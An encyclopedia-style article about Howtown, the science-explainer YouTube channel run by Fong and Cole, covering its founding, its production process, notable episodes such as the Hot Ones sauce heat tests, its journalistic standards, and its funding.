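Adam Cole has a master's degree in biology and trained to be a research scientist, but became a journalist after an internship at a tiny newspaper in northern California. In 2011 he joined the science desk at NPR, the American public radio network, and in 2014 he started its YouTube channel Skunk Bear, where he explained science with animation and songs. He and Fong kept meeting on panels. He later left NPR to produce episodes of *Explained* while she worked on Vox's YouTube channel. She noticed that, like her, he cared more about how scientists reached a result than about the result itself or the people involved.

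Fong spent about a year persuading Cole to start a channel with her. She wanted to call it "Methods", but they decided that was too dry, Cole told Luttrell in *SciComm Summer #20*, an episode of Opinion Science.

Fong and Cole first tried to make the show at Vox, which paid them to develop it. In a pilot called "How on Earth", they played purple aliens who find the golden record, a disc of sounds and images that NASA sent into space on the Voyager probes, and follow it to Earth to learn how science works here. After two episodes, they concluded that the alien story distracted from the explanations. They also recorded something closer to a podcast, a conversation about research methods with a few visuals. But digital media companies were short of money, and Vox could not support a new channel. Fong and Cole also thought that a company's overheads would hold the show back.

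Howtown combines the conversation from the second pilot with the narrated animation of a Vox explainer. Fong was encouraged by former colleagues who already had successful channels, including Johnny Harris, Cleo Abram and Phil Edwards, but she doubted she could run one alone.

Each episode answers the question "how do they know that?" about a headline, a public claim or something most people believe. Fong told Video Consortium that some journalists uncover new facts and others tell stories about people, while explainers like her provide a map. She and Cole planned to open each video with a map of a town that had neighbourhoods for different fields of knowledge, surrounded by forests of uncertainty. They never managed to draw it because ideas were hard to place on a map.

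The first episode, about how researchers know what colours dogs see, came out on 30 May 2024. Project C's *More former Vox video journalists join the creator revolution*, a newsletter by a former Vox colleague, announced it the day before. Storybench mistakenly dates the channel to March 2024, but the trailer appeared on 23 May, and Cole remembers publishing the first episode at the end of that month. Fong could therefore have left Vox as late as the spring of 2024.

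### How Fong and Cole make an episode

Fong and Cole take turns leading episodes, which usually run for 15 to 20 minutes and take about six weeks to make. Fong lives in Brooklyn and Cole in Bogotá, so they work mostly apart. Whoever leads an episode does nearly all the work on it, which Cole estimates at 98%.

They start by agreeing on a subject, a title and a thumbnail. In the channel's first months they often left the title and thumbnail until 11 p.m. the night before publication, although both strongly affect how many people watch. The lead then spends about three weeks reading papers and interviewing researchers. Fong enjoys this part most. She finds it "a kind of a miracle" that people agree to answer her questions about their life's work.

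Once the reporting is finished, the two record a video call of about two hours. The lead tells the story, and the other, who knows nothing about it, asks whatever comes to mind. The lead cuts short clips of the call into the narrated video, usually after a difficult passage, so that someone on screen can say they are lost when the viewer may be too. Vox's narrators had nobody to interrupt them. The lead then animates and edits the episode and sends two or three drafts to the other, often with a specific question, such as whether the introduction works.

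Many viewers don't believe the conversations are spontaneous. Cole gets comments every day accusing him of reading a script, and he told Luttrell that "a lot of people think we're AI". He suspects the editing gives this impression, because cutting two hours of recording down so far removes the stumbles that make people sound human. He now leaves more of them in, and drinks a coffee before recording so that he interrupts more.

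Fong and Cole have dropped other parts of the original format. Early episodes had fixed chapters on why the question was hard, how researchers answered it and what complicated the answer, but that structure didn't fit research that often runs into a new difficulty after each experiment. They also had well-known YouTubers ask the opening question, including Abram, who asked the one about dogs, hoping to attract their fans. Fewer came than they had hoped, and something strange to look at held viewers' attention better than a formal question.

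They also planned to publish every two weeks, which they could not have kept up for long. Each needed six weeks to make an episode, so together they could finish one every three weeks on average, and they had only four in reserve at the launch. By mid-2025 they were struggling to produce 20 minutes a month.

### The Hot Ones investigation

At the end of 2024, Fong and Cole tested the sauces from *Hot Ones*, a YouTube show on which Sean Evans interviews celebrities while they eat chicken wings in increasingly hot sauces. The show advertises each sauce's heat in Scoville heat units, the standard measure of how hot a pepper is. Fong investigated the sauces, and Cole reported on why peppers are hot, including research in which scientists picked peppers in different patches to find out what percentage of each patch was pungent.

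Peppers get their heat from capsaicin and related chemicals, called capsaicinoids. In the traditional test, a technician extracts these chemicals and dilutes them until trained tasters can no longer detect them. The Scoville figure is the number of times the technician has to dilute the extract. A jalapeño rates between 2,000 and 8,000, and a bell pepper, which has no capsaicinoids, rates zero. NIST, the US government's measurement institute, notes that the result depends on how much the technician extracts and how well trained the tasters are. Laboratories can also find the Scoville figure without tasters, by measuring the concentration of capsaicinoids in parts per million and multiplying by roughly 16.

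Fong and Cole sent every sauce from the show's 25th season to be tested. Only one was as hot as advertised, according to WiLD 94.1's *Are Hot Ones Hot Sauce Heat Levels A Lie?* (2024), an article from a Florida radio station that gives figures for three of them:

| Sauce | Advertised heat (Scoville units) | Measured heat (Scoville units) | Measured as a share of advertised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic Hot Sauce (first in the line-up) | 1,800 | 1,460 | 81% |
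| Little Dick's Ghost Pepper Pear (second) | 6,900 | 1,350 | 20% |
| Da Bomb | 135,600 | 179,000 | 132% |

The sauces also did not get steadily hotter. The second was slightly milder than the first, and the heat fell further before it rose. Da Bomb was hotter than every sauce after it. Fong and Cole found that the show's hottest sauces were in earlier seasons.

They suspect that the advertised figures describe the peppers, not the finished sauces. If a sauce is 2% pepper by weight and the pepper rates 1,000,000, the sauce should rate only about 20,000, because the other ingredients dilute the capsaicinoids. This could explain the large shortfalls, but not why Da Bomb was hotter than its label. Individual peppers also vary, so the first sauce's result might only reflect the batch, but a sauce with a fifth of its advertised heat is much harder to explain that way.

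The measurements fit with how guests often seem to recover after Da Bomb, which regular viewers may have noticed. FOODbible, a food news site, also noted that some guests find later sauces easier, but warned that people whose mouths are already burning are poor judges. It still gave Da Bomb's advertised figure and described the sauce as nowhere near the hottest on the show.

By early 2025 this was Howtown's most popular video. Fong called it "a little frivolous", but she liked using chemistry to check a marketing claim about a subject most people don't think of as hard science.

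### Other episodes

The second long episode, in June 2024, was about the Covid death toll and featured Hank Green, one of YouTube's best-known science presenters. Fong had already explained Covid mortality statistics for Vox.

Cole led an episode on whether moderate drinking is harmful, released in January 2025, when many people give up alcohol for the month. He wanted to explain why headlines about drinking contradict each other, so he picked studies from different periods. The oldest, from the 1980s, followed people in the San Francisco Bay Area. Studies of this kind can make moderate drinking look healthy because some of the non-drinkers used to drink and stopped when they became ill. A newer method, Mendelian randomization, partly avoids this problem by comparing people with different genes. Some people inherit variants that make alcohol unpleasant, so they tend to drink less. They get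 those variants by chance, which makes the comparison a little like a trial that randomly assigns people to drink different amounts.

Cole animated the people in these studies as little corks. Earlier in his career he had avoided graphs, because viewers of his NPR video about population growth began leaving at the exact frame where one appeared. Vox's producers changed his mind by drawing graphs piece by piece and explaining each axis first, as Fong did with the paper charts in her vaccine video.

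Fong led an episode on how Cold War nuclear tests help investigators catch forgers and ivory traders. The tests of the 1950s and early 1960s sharply raised the amount of carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon, in the atmosphere. Plants absorbed it and animals ate the plants, so tissue formed from those years onwards contains extra carbon-14 too. A tusk with the extra carbon-14 cannot come from an elephant that died before the tests, whatever date is on the seller's paperwork. A painting supposedly from 1910 should not contain it either. Carbon-14 testing is better at exposing fakes than at proving that a work is genuine, because a forger can paint on old canvas with old materials. In its *posts about Howtown*, the blog kottke.org noted that scientists have also used the extra carbon-14 to estimate how long Greenland sharks live.

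In 2026, Fong and Cole examined the evidence in the arson case over the Palisades Fire, which devastated part of Los Angeles in January 2025. Prosecutors argued that the defendant had started a smaller fire on New Year's Day, and that it smouldered in underground roots until strong winds revived it days later. They relied on camera footage, phone location data, burn patterns and laboratory experiments. The defence replied that nobody had found what lit the first fire and that there was no direct evidence against the defendant. The jury split 10–2, and the judge declared a mistrial.

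One dispute in the episode is about negative corpus, a method in which investigators conclude that someone set a fire because they have ruled out the other causes they can think of. This is risky when the fire has destroyed the evidence for those other causes. The case suits Howtown because the jury could not agree on how far to trust the investigators' methods.

AI has been a minor subject on the channel. The five episodes that kottke.org featured between the launch and mid-2026 were about dog vision, calories, hot sauce, carbon dating and arson.

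### Standards

Fong and Cole spent almost half of their trailer explaining how they work. They gave their qualifications and promised accuracy, transparency, accountability and independence, so that viewers could hold them to those standards. In practice, they use primary sources, publish corrections and say when the evidence is uncertain. Fong told Project C that these were "fairly basic norms of journalism", but that algorithmic feeds give people a lot of information with little sign of where it came from. She hoped viewers would start to expect the same from other creators.

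They also refuse sponsored content, in which a company pays for coverage. They read advertisements during episodes, but advertisers have no say in the rest of the video, according to *BTS of a Journalism YouTube Channel* in The Publish Press, a newsletter about online creators. Fong acknowledged that this is harder for YouTubers than for reporters at a news organisation, because they have to weigh the deals that brands offer them. Other people sold the advertising at Vox, whereas at Howtown Cole is the business manager and Fong runs social media.

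### Shorts and the audience

Fong chose YouTube because it shares more of its revenue with creators than other platforms do and lets journalists publish without approval from an editor or commissioner. But they then depend on YouTube's recommendations to reach viewers. "It's the gatekeepers or the algorithm. Choose your poison," she told Video Consortium.

Howtown's first long video got about a thousand views on its first day, while Fong was used to a million for a Vox video. Shorts, YouTube's brief vertical videos, did much better. In the summer of 2024, Fong said nearly all the channel's subscriber growth came from them. Storybench counted 959,000 subscribers and more than 186 million views in early 2025, before the channel's first anniversary. The subscriber count overstates the audience for the long episodes, since many people subscribed after seeing a Short.

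In 2024, Shorts were limited to 60 seconds, which left Fong and Cole little room for uncertainty and method, the two things they most want to explain. The format suits news better. That summer, Noah Lyles won the Olympic 100 metres by 0.005 seconds. Fong watched the race in the evening and the next morning made a Short about the camera used to determine the winner. Ordinary video, at 30 frames a second, would usually show both Lyles and the runner-up crossing the line in the same frame. The finish-line camera records up to 40,000 images a second, so it took about 200 images between the two finishes.

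Making a longer video takes too long to keep up with the news. After a gunman shot at Donald Trump at a rally in July 2024, Fong and Cole put everything else aside to explain how investigators determined what had happened. They finished 18 minutes of video in under two weeks, probably faster than either had ever worked, but still missed the peak of public interest.

Fong worries more about what short videos do to viewers, including herself. She called them "sugar rush" videos, easy to make and addictive, and asked what happens when people no longer actively choose what they watch. On The Gradient Podcast, before Howtown began, she had argued that audiences get the media they deserve, because publishers count every click and argument as engagement. She advised people who want careful explainers to click on them, finish them and share them. That advice is harder to follow in a feed that starts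 the next video automatically. She planned to make a few Shorts to introduce new people to the channel, but to put most of her effort into long videos and the supporters who pay for them.

### Income and staff

Fong and Cole lived on their savings at first. Other YouTubers had told them not to expect any money for at least a year. To protect themselves if advertising income fell or a video did badly, they set up an account on Patreon, a site where viewers pay creators monthly. In the first few months, this money helped cover software and licensing costs. Supporters join a monthly discussion of a scientific paper, and some are academics whom Fong and Cole can ask for help.

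The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, which funds public understanding of science, provided a grant in 2024. Its record, *Independent Media Initiative* (2024), lists $248,873 for an organisation of that name in Austin, Texas, to support 12 episodes of Howtown, science prizes and a festival panel. Even if all the money had gone to the episodes, it would have come to less than $21,000 each. Howtown's rules allow such a grant as long as Fong and Cole disclose it and choose the subjects themselves, and Sloan's record does not specify any subjects.

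Howtown's audience grew faster than its income. In January 2025, one of the pair said, "We're in the 'out on a limb' phase" (Dhanesha, 2025, *What the creators of Howtown learned in their first few months*, Nieman Lab). Around the same time, Fong told Storybench that subscriber growth had been better than they expected but the income was "not necessarily there".

By mid-2025 Howtown's finances looked somewhat better. Cole told Luttrell that about a third of its income came from sponsors whose ads the hosts read out, a third from YouTube's own ads and a third from Patreon, though the first two had recently brought in more as viewing figures rose. Cole and Fong had hired a contract animator and hoped to make the job permanent, then add an editor, for a team of four. Cole said they were still "barely hanging on". They were deciding whether to cover narrower subjects, which need less research,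 or to publish less often.
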